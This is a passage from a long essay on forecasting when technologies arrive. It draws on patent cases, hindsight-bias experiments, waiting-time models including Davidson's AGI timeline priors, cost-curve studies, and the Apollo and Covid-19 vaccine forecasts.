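The dates of the failures matter. The Court decided a second case in the same opinion, about a pump sprayer built into a bottle of insecticide. Manufacturers had wanted a sprayer that would not leak during shipping, and a company called Calmar had tried to make one but had not fully succeeded. By 1956 Baxter Scoggin, of Cook Chemical, had perfected a design that became widely used. But a 1953 patent for a cap over a pouring spout already showed a very similar seal. The Court held that Scoggin's design was obvious, and that failures from before the 1953 patent were "wholly irrelevant".

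The last component arrived in 1953, so we can't learn anything from earlier failures about *D*, the delay after the last component. A forecaster who counts failures should likewise separate those that came before the last component from those that came after, because ten failed attempts made before a vital part existed are much less discouraging than two made afterwards.

The sprayer also shows that an obvious invention can take years to arrive. Scoggin needed up to three years after the seal appeared, even though the industry badly wanted the product. The Court thought it irrelevant that apparently nobody had searched the Patent Office for an answer. That may be fair when deciding who deserves a patent, but engineers who have never heard of a seal cannot use it.

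### The battery that experts doubted

Bert Adams developed the disputed battery after experimenting at home for several years. The Supreme Court's *US v. Adams* (1966) describes it as two electrodes, one of magnesium and one of cuprous chloride (a compound of copper and chlorine), in plain or salt water. It was the first practical battery with a nearly constant voltage that people could store dry and start by adding water. It was also light for the current it supplied. Its main disadvantage was that nobody could switch it off, because the chemical reactions continued even when it was powering nothing.

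Adams applied for a patent in December 1941 and soon offered the battery to the Army and Navy. Scientists from the Army's Signal Corps watched demonstrations, ran their own tests and did not believe the battery was workable. In December 1942 George Vinal, an eminent battery expert at the National Bureau of Standards, called the inventor's data "far from convincing". The Signal Corps changed its mind in November 1943, and the government began buying the batteries from other companies without telling Adams, who found out in 1955.

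Before the Supreme Court, the government's lawyers argued from a list of parts. Batteries with zinc and silver chloride electrodes were old, they said, and earlier publications showed that one could replace the zinc with magnesium and the silver chloride with cuprous chloride. The Court replied that if these were simple substitutions, the new battery should have behaved like the old ones, but it did far better. The same publications also gave reasons not to try it. Batteries that heated up and kept running when disconnected seemed impractical, and the liquids that had worked in earlier water-activated batteries were harmful to magnesium. (The heat turned out to be useful, because it kept the battery working at −54 °C.)

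The Court counted the experts' disbelief in Adams's favour and upheld his patent. This is a serious problem for the claim that a technology is due once its parts exist. If skilled people sincerely thought a combination would fail, few of them would have planned a project around it. The claim was meant to explain why experts dismiss machines that need only engineering, but by the Court's reasoning, their dismissal is evidence that the machine needed more than engineering.

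One reply is that some experts disbelieve because they have not done the calculation. This was partly true of Simon Newcomb's case against the aeroplane. He never worked out how much an engine could weigh, so his disbelief, though sincere, shows little about what a skilled designer could have predicted.

One can tell the two kinds of disbelief apart by redoing the calculation with only the figures people had at the time. Octave Chanute had done this for the aeroplane's engine by 1894, and the result favoured flight. For the battery, modern values of the electrode potentials give about 2.5 volts for magnesium and cuprous chloride, against about 1.0 for zinc and silver chloride. A gram of magnesium can also supply 2.7 times as much charge as a gram of zinc. A chemist in 1938 could have seen from such figures that magnesium was attractive in principle.

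Calculations would not have shown how quickly the magnesium would corrode in the finished battery or how steady the voltage would be. Real cells of this type give only about 1.5 volts. The important unknown was what happened where the metal met the liquid. Somebody had to build the battery to find out, so the experts had not overlooked an easy calculation that would have settled the matter.

It also matters who the doubters were and what they doubted. Newcomb was an astronomer, and Chanute, who knew the field better, disagreed with him. Vinal was a specialist who later wrote the standard textbook on such batteries, but he was objecting to the data from an unknown inventor who made large claims. Caution about such data is reasonable whatever the chemistry. A 1928 patent is better evidence of doubt about the chemistry itself. Its author wrote that, as far as he knew, all attempts to develop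 a magnesium cell had failed and people generally thought the metal commercially unusable. He could not have been reacting to Adams, who had not yet invented anything.

People can doubt the same machine in both ways. A better calculation would have answered Newcomb's objection about weight, but no calculation available in 1901 would have shown him how to balance an aeroplane. It therefore helps forecasters to ask which part of the machine the experts doubt, and whether existing figures can settle the question.

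### How knowing the outcome changes the judgment

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published the classic experiments on hindsight in 1975, and a medical journal reprinted them as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003). In the first, students read a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. One group got only the passage, while four others also got a sentence giving the outcome. This outcome differed from group to group, so three of the four were false. All the students then estimated, from the information in the passage, how likely each outcome had been. The table gives the results for one set of 100 students, 20 in each group.

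| Outcome | Average estimate, no outcome given | Average estimate by those told it had happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons, using four events and several sets of students. The estimate rose in every one, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. Being told that an event had happened roughly doubled the odds that students gave it. If the same were true of inventions, one that well-informed people would have given one chance in three would later seem to have had an even chance.

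Students' beliefs about who had won also affected which facts they thought mattered. The passage mentioned that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". In one set of students, those who thought the British had won rated the relevance of this fact at 5.8 on a seven-point scale, while those who thought the Gurkhas had won rated it at 4.1. The same effect can occur in histories of invention. Because Adams's battery worked, the earlier patents on magnesium and cuprous chloride look like steps towards it. If it had failed, the old warnings about magnesium would now look decisive.

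In a second experiment, Fischhoff told students the outcome but asked them to answer as if they didn't know it. They still overestimated what they would have known. A third experiment showed that people also overestimate what others had known. A court makes the same mistake when it credits an ordinary practitioner with too much foresight.

Some of this change may be justified because, as Fischhoff acknowledges, an outcome can teach us something about how likely it was. The success of Adams's battery is good evidence that magnesium works in water-activated cells, and a forecaster should use it when judging the next such cell. But that success does not show that anybody in 1938 could have known magnesium would work.

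*Patently Non-Obvious* (Mandel, 2006) tested how hindsight affects patent decisions. Mock jurors judged whether the same invention was obvious, but only some of them knew that someone had already made it. Knowing this distorted their judgment more than hindsight distorts other legal judgments. Neither explicit warnings about hindsight nor evidence such as a long-felt need helped.

Warnings have failed in other experiments too. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, asked people whether a town should take, or should have taken, precautions against a flood. One group judged in foresight, another in hindsight, and a third in hindsight with a procedure meant to reduce the bias. Temple Law's *When a Jury Easily Predicts the Past* reports that in an experiment of this kind, 57.7 per cent of people judging in hindsight found the city liable, compared with 56 per cent of those who were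 also warned about hindsight.

These results also weaken the evidence from patent records, because examiners read the inventor's description of a combination before they decide whether it was obvious. One possible remedy is to have people judge obviousness before they learn what the inventor did. Historians of technology can rarely do this, because everyone they could ask already knows that inventions such as the aeroplane work.

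### Writing the prediction down first

Forecasters can avoid the problem by recording their judgment before the event rather than relying on memory. Blank and colleagues describe a 1975 study in which Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people to predict the results of President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union. The participants later remembered their predictions as closer to the actual results than they had been.

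For a new technology, the record should list the components, the interfaces between them and the expected result. An interface is where two components meet and pass force, heat, current or information to each other. For each interface, the forecaster writes down what it has to do, what existing measurements suggest it will do, and the margin for error. The table shows what such a record might have looked like for the pedal and the battery, though hindsight has no doubt affected the choice of entries.

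| | Pedal with sensor | Adams's battery |
|---|---|---|
| Components | Adjustable pedal, electronic sensor | Magnesium, cuprous chloride, water |
| Critical interface | Sensor and fixed pivot | Magnesium and water |
| Evidence before anyone built it | Patents recommending such a mounting | Reports of failed magnesium cells |
| Expected result | Works, with little wear on the wires | Unknown, probably fails |

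The list of components is complete for both ordinary engineering and invention, which differ only in the last two rows. If skilled people cannot work out the expected result from existing figures, they do not yet know that their methods will be enough. They may still be right to try, but a forecaster should not assume the work only needs time.

The record should also include a date, a probability and a definition of success, so that nobody can adjust the prediction later. Several skilled people should fill it in separately, since agreement means less if they have already seen each other's answers. This would supply the kind of written evidence the appeals court wanted in the KSR case, which people seldom produce unprompted.

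A written check can't cover a combination that nobody has thought of, or an interface that nobody knows is important. But it keeps a record of the failures, which collections of famous mistakes leave out. If forecasters give each of 20 combinations an 80 per cent chance of working, about 16 should work. If only ten do, they are overestimating how much of the work is engineering and can lower their next estimates.

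## From missing parts to a date

Even with a complete list of components, a forecaster needs a model of how the missing ones arrive to predict a date, and the right model depends on what is missing. In 1937, before fission was discovered, anyone thinking about atomic energy could only guess how often physicists find something that useful. The British committee of 1941 could estimate how long it would take to build a separation plant. Forecasts of these two kinds can have the same average wait and still differ tenfold in the probability that the technology arrives within five years.

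### Arrival on no schedule

The simplest model gives a capability the same small chance of arriving in every short period, for as long as it has not arrived. This chance, expressed per year, is the hazard rate, *r*. To find the chance of arrival within *t* years, divide that time into *n* short periods. The capability fails to arrive in any one of them with probability 1 − *rt*/*n*, so it fails in all of them with probability (1 − *rt*/*n*)ⁿ. As the periods get shorter, this approaches *e*^(−*rt*). The chance of arrival is therefore

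*P*(*t*) = 1 − *e*^(−*rt*),

and the average wait is 1/*r* years. If the average wait is 20 years, *r* is 5 per cent a year, and the capability has a 22 per cent chance of arriving within five years and a 63 per cent chance within twenty.

In this model, the expected wait doesn't shrink as years pass, so the capability is never overdue. If thirty years go by without success, the chance of success in the next five is still 22 per cent, and the average remaining wait is still 20 years.

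This reasonably describes a discovery that nobody knows how to look for, or that might come from any of many laboratories. It fits Szilard's position in 1934 fairly well. He knew what he needed an element to do, but another year of failed work on beryllium or indium did not bring him a year closer to uranium.

### What years of failure show

The formula assumes that the forecaster knows *r*, but forecasters rarely do. They can learn about it by waiting, because a long run of failures suggests that *r* is low.

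The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a rule for such cases. Each year counts as a trial with a fixed but unknown chance of success, and every chance from 0 to 1 is assumed to be equally likely at the start. After *n* failures and no successes, the chance that the next trial succeeds is 1/(*n* + 2), as if one success and one failure had been seen before the count began. The chance of at least one success in the next *k* trials is *k*/(*n* + *k* + 1).

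Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, applied this rule to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human, for no more money. He counted from 1956, when AI research began as a field. With 64 failures by 2020, the rule gave a 1/66 chance of success in the next year and a 16/81 chance, or about 20 per cent, by 2036.

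Davidson did not trust this answer. The rule gives any project a 50 per cent chance of success in its first year and a 91 per cent chance within ten, which is absurd for an ambitious piece of research. The ten-year figure also depends on an arbitrary choice of time unit, since counting in months instead of years raises it to 99 per cent.

Davidson's solution was to choose a more sensible starting point. In the version he mostly uses, if the chance of success in the first year is 1/*N*, the chance after *n* years of failure is 1/(*N* + *n*). He based *N* on the history of other ambitious projects and settled on 300, though he considered anything from 100 to 1,000 plausible. He called his arguments for these numbers fairly weak. With *N* at 300, the 64 years of failure lower the annual chance only from 1/300 to 1/364, and the chance of AGI by 2036 is about 4 per cent. The forecast is low almost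 entirely because Davidson assumed the problem was hard to begin with.

Giving every year the same chance of success also makes little sense if much more research is done each year than in the past. Davidson tried giving the same chance to each 1 per cent increase in the total research done to date, which raised the estimate to 8 per cent. Using the computing power behind the largest AI systems instead raised it to 15 per cent. His overall estimate, which combined the three methods and allowed for the possibility that AGI is impossible, was 8 per cent.

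The estimate also depends on when the counting starts. As with the leakproof sprayer, a forecaster can learn little from failures that happened before the last component existed. When Davidson started the count in 2000 instead of 1956, his highest estimates rose considerably because he no longer counted most of the failures.

The model's main weakness is that it accounts only for success or failure. Davidson calculated that if nobody had built AGI by 2025, his central estimate for 2036 should fall from 8 per cent to 4.6 per cent. The drop would be the same whether AI had stood still or improved enormously. He deliberately left out evidence about progress so that he could find a reasonable starting point before considering that evidence.

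Davidson thinks this approach suits projects whose difficulty is deeply uncertain, where nothing points to a particular date or a latest possible one. If people can measure progress and its speed, they should use those measurements instead. He also warns against the common shortcut of assuming that something will continue for about as long as it has already lasted. A building that went up a month ago will probably stand for more than another month, because we know how long buildings last.

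### One long step or four short ones

Now suppose that the 20-year wait consists of four steps that must happen one after another, each with its own constant hazard rate and an average wait of five years. The average total wait is still 20 years, but the chance that the capability arrives within five years falls from 22 per cent to 2 per cent, because all four steps would have to go unusually fast.

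If *k* steps remain and each takes *a* years on average, the chance of finishing within *t* years is

*P*(*t*) = 1 − *e*^(−*t*/*a*) × [1 + *t*/*a* + (*t*/*a*)²/2! + … + (*t*/*a*)^(*k*−1)/(*k*−1)!].

The sum in brackets covers the cases of finishing too few steps in the time, from zero to *k* − 1.

| Steps finished | Average wait remaining | Chance of arrival within 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 years | 2% |
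| One | 15 years | 8% |
| Two | 10 years | 26% |
| Three | 5 years | 63% |

The capability is absent in all four rows. A forecaster who assumed a constant hazard rate would estimate 22 per cent every time, which is much too high at the start and much too low at the end.

Someone who knew about the steps but not which ones were finished would be in between. At the start, this person should put the chance of the capability arriving in the next five years at 2 per cent. After ten years without it, the chance for the following five should be 24 per cent, and after thirty years 46 per cent, because by then most of the steps are probably complete. A long wait therefore raises the estimate, unlike under Laplace's rule, where it lowers the estimate.

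The difference depends on what the forecaster is unsure about. A long wait makes it more likely that more steps are finished, but also that the steps are harder than people thought. Someone unsure about both has to balance the two effects. Davidson tried this with a model of ten steps of unknown difficulty, adjusted so that the chance of success in the first hundred years matched that of his one-step model. The ten-step model gave a very low annual chance in the early decades, but after about fifty years the two models agreed to within a factor of two. By then, the ten-step model allowed for the possibility that only one step remained.

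This weakens the last step of the argument about existing parts, which says that modeling a technology as a bolt from the blue must be wrong. That model is poor when people can see which steps are finished. But when nobody knows which steps are finished or how hard they are, it may do nearly as well as a more elaborate model.

The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) describes "backcasting", in which planners imagine a future capability, work backwards to the present, and note the signposts that would show progress along the way. The Council notes that this is difficult when a technology combines two or more well-understood ones, because forecasters find it hard to recognise the early signs when none of the parts is new. Some of the most disruptive technologies, such as smartphones and improvised bombs, came about this way.

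Sometimes people can work on all the parts at once. The capability then takes as long as the slowest part, plus the delay *D* for joining them. If four parts take five years each on average, the first is finished after an average of 5/4 years, the second after a further 5/3, the third after another 5/2 and the last after another 5, which adds up to 10.4 years. A project with three of its four parts ready is therefore, on average, only about halfway through.

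Working in parallel nearly halves the wait, but somebody has to pay for all the parts before knowing whether any of them will succeed. A government at war may do this, but a small company usually can't, so it will take the risky steps one at a time.

These calculations also assume that the list of steps is complete. If it leaves out a fifth step as long as the others, the chance of success within five years of finishing the third step falls from 63 to 26 per cent. The calculations also treat delays in different steps as independent, although a team that has underestimated three steps has probably underestimated the fourth.

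### How much better a part has to get

Often a part exists but is too heavy, weak or expensive. If it improves at a steady rate, the time until it is good enough is

*t* = *d* × log₂ *F*,

where *F* is the factor by which it still has to improve and *d* is the time it takes to double. A part that has to become eight times better needs three doublings. At two years per doubling this takes six years, and at three years per doubling it takes nine.

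For a part that improves quickly, a mistake about *F* changes the forecast date fairly little. If performance doubles every two years, needing a sixteenfold improvement instead of an eightfold one adds only two years, and even a tenfold mistake adds less than seven. But if the requirement is a lower cost and costs fall by 10 per cent a year, they take about seven years to halve, so a forecaster who is wrong by a factor of two will be about seven years out.

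The aeroplane's engine had to reach a threshold of this kind. By Chanute's figures, the weight of steam engines per horsepower halved nearly three times between 1890 and 1894. A forecaster who extended that trend could have predicted when the engine would be light enough, but not when the aeroplane would fly, because it still lacked a means of balance.

A threshold can make steady progress look like a sudden breakthrough. While a part's performance rises from an eighth of what a machine needs to a quarter and then to a half, the machine does not work, and people who watch only the machine see no progress. After one more doubling, it works. Anyone who had been measuring the part and knew the threshold could have predicted this.

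Trends can also stop, and the National Research Council cautions that extrapolation works only as long as the forces behind the trend persist. It also describes methods that fit an S-shaped curve to a technology's growth to estimate when it will mature. A forecaster who extends the steep middle of such a curve will predict too early a date for the threshold, which the technology may never reach.

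### When nobody knows which kind of step remains

Sometimes a forecaster cannot tell whether the missing step requires engineering or a discovery, as with de Forest's tube before it worked as an amplifier. One solution is to make a forecast for each possibility and take a weighted average.

Suppose the forecaster thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that only one ordinary step remains, taking five years on average, and a 30 per cent chance that the technology still needs an unknown discovery, with a hazard rate of 2 per cent a year. The chance of arrival within five years is 63 per cent in the first case and 10 per cent in the second, so the weighted average is 0.7 × 63 + 0.3 × 10, or about 47 per cent. The table shows how this average changes when only the 70/30 split changes.

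| Weight on one ordinary step | Chance within 5 years | Chance within 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 58% | 92% |
| 70% | 47% | 79% |
| 50% | 36% | 66% |
| 30% | 26% | 53% |
| 10% | 15% | 39% |

Two people can therefore agree about how long the engineering would take and how often discoveries happen, and still give chances of 58 and 15 per cent. Changing the rate of discovery has much less effect. Doubling it to 4 per cent a year raises the 47 per cent only to 50. A good deal of the disagreement about a technology's date may be over whether the remaining work is engineering at all, even though the arguments often sound like they are about speed.

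The weight on there being only one ordinary step left should fall as years pass without success, because somebody would probably have finished such a step within five years. After five years, the weight should drop from 70 per cent to 49, and the chance of success in the next five years from 47 per cent to 36. After ten years, the figures are 28 and 24 per cent. Someone who keeps saying "five more years" with the same confidence is not making this correction.

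The mathematics can't supply the first weight. A written record of how often the forecaster has been right about such steps can help.

### Do the trends last?

Threshold forecasts depend on components improving at a predictable rate, which researchers have tested mostly with costs. The two best-known rules come from aircraft and computer chips. In 1936 the American aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright proposed that a product's cost falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number ever made doubles. Moore's law, named after Gordon Moore of the chipmaker Intel, originally described the number of transistors on a chip. Its general form is that a technology's cost falls by a fixed percentage each year.

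*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) compared these and several other rules on 62 technologies and found that Wright's and Moore's performed almost equally well, because production of most of these technologies grew exponentially. If output doubles every few years, a fixed fall in cost per doubling is also a fixed fall per year. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that when one rule predicts too much progress, the other usually does too, and by a similar amount.

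The two rules imply different things about dates, however. If Moore's is right, a buyer can wait for the price to fall. If Wright's is right, the price falls because people buy the product, so the date depends on how much they want it. *The manifold problems of technology forecasting* calls this human factor the main difficulty in predicting technology. Many people expected railways to replace horses, for example, but the number of horses in Britain kept rising until 1905 because travellers and goods still had to get to the station.

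Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, measured how far off forecasts of this kind would have been. They collected yearly costs for 66 technologies, from transistors to Japanese beer, and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. For each one, they made forecasts as if from a past year, using the trend over the previous six years of data, and compared them with what happened. This gave them more than 6,000 forecasts, up to 20 years ahead.

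In their model, the logarithm of the cost falls by the same amount each year, apart from a random shock, and the shocks accumulate. In the simplest version, the average squared error, measured in units of the yearly variance, is proportional to

*τ* + *τ*²/*m*,

where *τ* is the number of years ahead and *m* is the number of yearly changes used to estimate the trend. The first term comes from future shocks, and the second from getting the trend slightly wrong. The second becomes the larger one as soon as the forecast looks further ahead than the data look back. The real errors grew with time much as this predicts. They were larger overall, because a good or bad year tended to be followed by another of the same kind, but the model fitted well once Farmer and Lafond allowed for that.

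These are good results for a simple method that uses no information about how the technologies work. But Farmer and Lafond chose the 53 by looking at the whole record, which a forecaster in the past could not have done. They left out 13 others, including nuclear electricity, which had become more expensive. For several decades, expert forecasts of its cost in the United States were too low by a factor of about three. Over longer periods, even the 53 tended to improve slightly more slowly than the method predicted.

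Farmer and Lafond worked out one example in full, the solar panel. Its price had fallen by about 10 per cent a year since 1980, to 82 cents per watt in 2013. They expected the fall to continue, but gave a chance of about 5 per cent that panels would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013. Extending their trend to 2023 gives about 30 cents per watt, or about 33 cents in 2020 dollars. In a later dataset, the actual price that year was about 26 cents in 2020 dollars. The comparison is rough because the sources differ, but the forecast was close and slightly too high.

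A fairly accurate cost forecast can still give a vague date. For solar prices ten years ahead, the formula gives a typical error of about a factor of two in either direction. If prices fall 10 per cent a year, they take about seven years to halve. So if a use of solar power depends on a price that the trend would reach in ten years, that use could easily come seven years earlier or later.

### The part that does not get cheaper

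The later dataset comes from Baumgärtner and Farmer's *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (2026), which forecasts the costs of solar and wind power component by component. They found that the price of solar panels and the cost of everything else needed to install them have both fallen by about 12 per cent a year since 1990. Wind turbines have become about 4 per cent cheaper a year, but the other costs of building a wind farm have not fallen. They suggest that much of the saving came from making turbines bigger, which also makes them harder to install.

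If these trends continue, solar electricity will cost about 8 dollars per megawatt-hour in 2050. Wind will cost about 43 dollars and eventually level off at about 35, because cheaper turbines can't reduce the other costs. Suppose a factory becomes worthwhile once it can buy power at 30 dollars. Extending the past fall in wind's total cost would give a date when wind power reaches that price, because the total doesn't show that one component isn't improving. In the forecast by components, wind power never becomes that cheap.

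Baumgärtner and Farmer tested their method by removing recent data and forecasting them from the earlier years, and the forecasts matched the data to within the expected error. They did not test the worldwide trends this way, because two short series would have shown very little, and relied instead on earlier studies of other technologies. The floor for wind therefore depends on the assumption that a component will stay expensive because it has been expensive for about three decades. Experts have been wrong about this kind of assumption before, although this forecast at least has a plausible reason behind it.

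The difference between Wright's and Moore's laws will soon matter for solar power too. At current growth rates, solar and wind would supply all the world's useful energy by about 2036, so their growth has to slow before then. If costs depend on production, they will then fall more slowly, and solar power in 2050 will cost 12 to 15 dollars instead of 8.

Baumgärtner and Farmer also compared their results with about 570 scenarios from the large computer models that climate researchers use. More than 85 per cent of the scenarios assumed higher costs for solar power than Baumgärtner and Farmer's middle forecast. Most of the gap came from out-of-date starting figures, not from different assumptions about progress. Some scenarios had less solar capacity in 2040 than the world already has. Newcomb made the same mistake when he left the petrol engine out of his case against flight. Forecasters can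 check what a part can do today much more easily than they can predict its future.

### Where there is no trend to extend

Cost curves describe things that people already make and sell. Forecasters can use them to estimate when a capability will arrive if it needs only a cheaper or better version of an existing part, but not to predict when a new kind of part will first appear or how long it will take to combine it with the others. Forecasts based on a curve can also miss a sudden jump.

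A trend in what people have built can break either because something new has become possible or because someone is willing to spend much more than usual. The first nuclear weapons depended on a discovery. They were far more powerful for their weight than any earlier explosive, and no curve of explosive power would have predicted them. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship of 1858, was much larger than any earlier ship but required no new discovery. Somebody was willing to pay for a ship that size, and its owners lost a great deal of money.

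Without a trend, forecasters usually ask experts. Farmer and Lafond point out that experts may share the same information, follow one another or have a stake in the answer, and that it is very hard to assess how accurate their forecasts are. Farmer and Lafond still recommend using expert opinion alongside trends.

The National Research Council warns that long-range forecasts quickly go out of date, because a discovery can make an unlikely prediction inevitable. Once someone makes the missing discovery, a constant-hazard forecast no longer applies, and the forecaster has to make a new one based on the remaining steps.

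## How forecasts turned out when the parts existed

The British committee of 1941 predicted when the atomic bomb would be ready to within two years, but that was a single wartime project. People also published dates for the Moon landing, the Covid-19 vaccines and the driverless car when most of the parts already existed. The Moon landing happened on time, the vaccines arrived earlier than forecast, and the cars arrived later.

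### The Moon landing

In May 1959 a committee of engineers from NASA, the American space agency, listed nine steps in space travel, from putting a man in space to landing on Mars or Venus. NASA's *Minutes of Meeting of Research Steering Committee on Manned Space Flight* (1959) record that the members could not agree whether to aim for a flight round the Moon or a landing. George Low, who ran human spaceflight at headquarters, argued for a landing, partly because it would win support more easily.

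In December 1960 a panel of President Eisenhower's Science Advisory Committee, under the chemist Donald Hornig, concluded that a Moon landing could not come before about 1975. It estimated that a flight round the Moon would cost about $8 billion and a landing a further $26 billion to $38 billion. Less than two months later, a group led by Low gave NASA's management a plan for a landing between 1968 and 1970, at a total cost of about $7 billion, according to *Chariots for Apollo*, a history of the lunar spacecraft.

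The group believed that the landing required "no invention or breakthrough", but it still expected surprises. In its plan, which NASA later published, it named two serious unknowns: the effects of long periods of weightlessness on people, and how to protect a crew from radiation. Complete answers were several years away, and either could change the whole design. Heating was another problem, because a spacecraft returning from the Moon has about twice the energy of a satellite returning from orbit, and the glowing gas around it gives off heat that earlier designers had been able to ignore. The group thought research would supply the basic information on such problems within three to five years.

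It also kept two routes open. NASA could launch six or seven Saturn C-2 rockets, using most of them to fuel a single stage in orbit, or it could build a giant rocket called Nova that might fly straight to the Moon. If one route ran into trouble, NASA could speed up work on the other.

Apollo 11 landed on 20 July 1969, in the middle of the group's forecast range, but NASA used neither of the group's routes and never built the C-2 or Nova. It used one Saturn V rocket and a small landing craft that separated from the main ship in lunar orbit and later rejoined it. The group had forecast the function correctly but not the device, which fits Gilfillan's rule.

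The plan also underestimated the cost. In 1973 NASA told Congress that Apollo had cost about $25 billion, or 3.6 times the estimate. That figure includes five later landings and some inflation, but NASA had already spent more than $20 billion by the first landing. The spacecraft was also heavier than planned. Apollo 11 sent about 44 tonnes towards the Moon, compared with the 27 to 36 tonnes in the plan, even though its route was chosen to save weight.

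| Estimate | Landing | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Hornig panel, December 1960 | 1975 at the earliest | $34 to 46 billion |
| Low's group, February 1961 | 1968 to 1970 | $7 billion |
| Robert Seamans, NASA, March 1961 | 1973, or 1970 with more money | |
| James Webb, head of NASA, April 1961 | | $20 to 40 billion |
| NASA study group, June 1961 | 1967 | |
| Outcome | July 1969 | about $25 billion |

Low's date held largely because NASA's budget rose above the planned level. Six weeks after Low's report, Seamans, who managed NASA's programmes, expected a landing in 1973 at the planned level of funding. In April the Soviet Union put Yuri Gagarin into orbit, and in May President Kennedy asked Congress to commit the country to a landing before the end of the decade. NASA's funding peaked at more than 4 per cent of the federal budget. The Hornig panel's date may have been reasonable for a programme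 without that money, and its cost estimate was closer to the actual cost than Low's.

*A Feasible Approach for an Early Manned Lunar Landing* (Fleming, 1961), a study NASA ordered before Kennedy's speech, forecast a landing in 1967, about two years too early. Like other staged forecasts, it set out each task and when it had to happen.

The Soviet Union also tried to land a man on the Moon. It knew the same physics as the United States and began with more powerful rockets, but its N1 Moon rocket failed on all four launches between 1969 and 1972. So if we judge only by Apollo, we will overestimate how reliably a large budget turns known parts into a finished machine on time.

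### The vaccines that came early

Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the new coronavirus on 11 January 2020. Anyone judging by past vaccines would have expected a long wait for one against it. Pronker, Weenen and colleagues (2013), in *Risk in Vaccine Research and Development Quantified*, found that the average vaccine took 10.7 years from laboratory work to market and had a 6 per cent chance of getting there.

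Specialists were also cautious about how quickly a coronavirus vaccine could be developed. In *Why a coronavirus vaccine could take way longer than a year*, Akpan (2020) reports that one specialist said in April 2020 that even 12 to 18 months would be "absolutely unprecedented". In *The time of trials*, Holmes (2020) reports that Barney Graham, deputy director of the US government's Vaccine Research Center, said in July that he had never seen a vaccine take less than about 20 years.

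The most useful record is a late June 2020 survey of 28 vaccine experts with a median of 25 years' experience. In *Expert Forecasts of COVID-19 Vaccine Development Timelines*, Kane, Moyer and colleagues (2020) asked each expert for a best guess, an earliest date and a latest date for three milestones. The table compares the typical answers, taken from *McGill-CMU Study* (Kish, 2020), with what happened in the United States.

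| Milestone | Best guess | Earliest | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results from a trial of at least 5,000 people | March 2021 | December 2020 | November 2020 |
| Vaccine for those at highest risk | March or April 2021 | February 2021 | December 2020 |
| Vaccine for the general public | September or October 2021 | June 2021 | April 2021 |

All three milestones came before the typical expert's earliest date. An expert who gives an earliest date would be surprised by anything sooner, so the ranges were both too narrow and too late.

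Professional forecasters made the same mistake. Good Judgment, a company that pays people with good forecasting records to make predictions, asked when the United States would have distributed enough Covid-19 vaccine doses for 25 million people. On 25 May 2020 its forecasters gave a 9 per cent chance that this would happen by the end of March 2021, according to Bloomberg Businessweek's *Covid-19 Vaccine Is a Long Way Off, Forecasters Say*. It happened by early February 2021, counting vaccines with emergency authorisation. The forecasters also gave a 37 per cent chance that it would happen after March 2022 or not at all, down from 51 per cent a week earlier.

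A forecaster who says 9 per cent should see the event happen about one time in eleven, so this result alone proves little. But another panel was also too pessimistic. *Aggregating human judgment probabilistic predictions of the safety, efficacy, and timing* (McAndrew, Cambeiro and Besiroglu, 2022) combined predictions from experts and trained forecasters. In June 2020 the panel's middle estimate for the first American or European approval of a vaccine was May 2021, and in July it was April. It also thought a DNA or RNA vaccine would most likely be 65 per cent effective, but the first ones were about 95 per cent effective. Its later forecasts of the American approval date were better.

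These groups had read much the same news and expert warnings, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. A writer in UnHerd suspected that experts had been trying to manage expectations, and that forecasters had anchored on how long vaccines take in "peacetime". However, most of the more than 1,000 virus researchers surveyed in May 2020 thought a vaccine was likely within 18 months. *Expert Opinions on the Most Promising Treatments and Vaccine Candidates for COVID-19*, which reported the survey, called this view very optimistic, but it turned out to be right.

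### What was ready, and what money added

The average development time for past vaccines was a poor guide because it combined projects that had their parts with projects that did not. *Probability of Success and Timelines for the Development of Vaccines* (MacPherson, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2020) followed 220 vaccine candidates for new and returning viral diseases. The successful ones took from six weeks to almost 14 years to get from the second phase of human trials to an American licence. The fastest were the 2009 swine flu vaccines, which manufacturers made by putting a new strain through a process they already used for seasonal flu vaccines.

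Covid-19 fell somewhere between swine flu and a disease that nobody knew how to vaccinate against. The first two vaccines in the United States, one from Pfizer and its German partner BioNTech and the other from the American company Moderna, use messenger RNA (mRNA), which carries instructions for the body's cells to make a harmless piece of the virus. Researchers had reported in 2005 how to alter RNA so that it provokes less inflammation. They could protect it in tiny fat particles, which an approved drug had used since 2018. By 2017, while working on a related virus, Graham and others had found how to hold the coronavirus "spike" protein in the shape that the immune system needs to recognize. Once the virus's genetic sequence was public, designing the vaccine took days.

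Nobody had licensed an mRNA vaccine, or any vaccine against a human coronavirus, when Kane's experts gave a 40 per cent chance that the first large trial would fail to show a benefit. That seems fair for a combination whose parts had worked separately. Their larger mistake was about how long the remaining steps would take.

The table sets the average length of each step, from Pronker and colleagues, beside Moderna's times.

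| Step | Average past vaccine | Moderna |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory and animal work | 18 months | 2 months |
| Phase 1 trial (safety) | 30 months | 2½ months |
| Phase 2 trial (dose and immune response) | 34 months | 2 months |
| Phase 3 trial (protection) | 32 months | 4 months |
| Regulator's decision | 15 months | under 3 weeks |
| Total | 10.7 years | 11 months |

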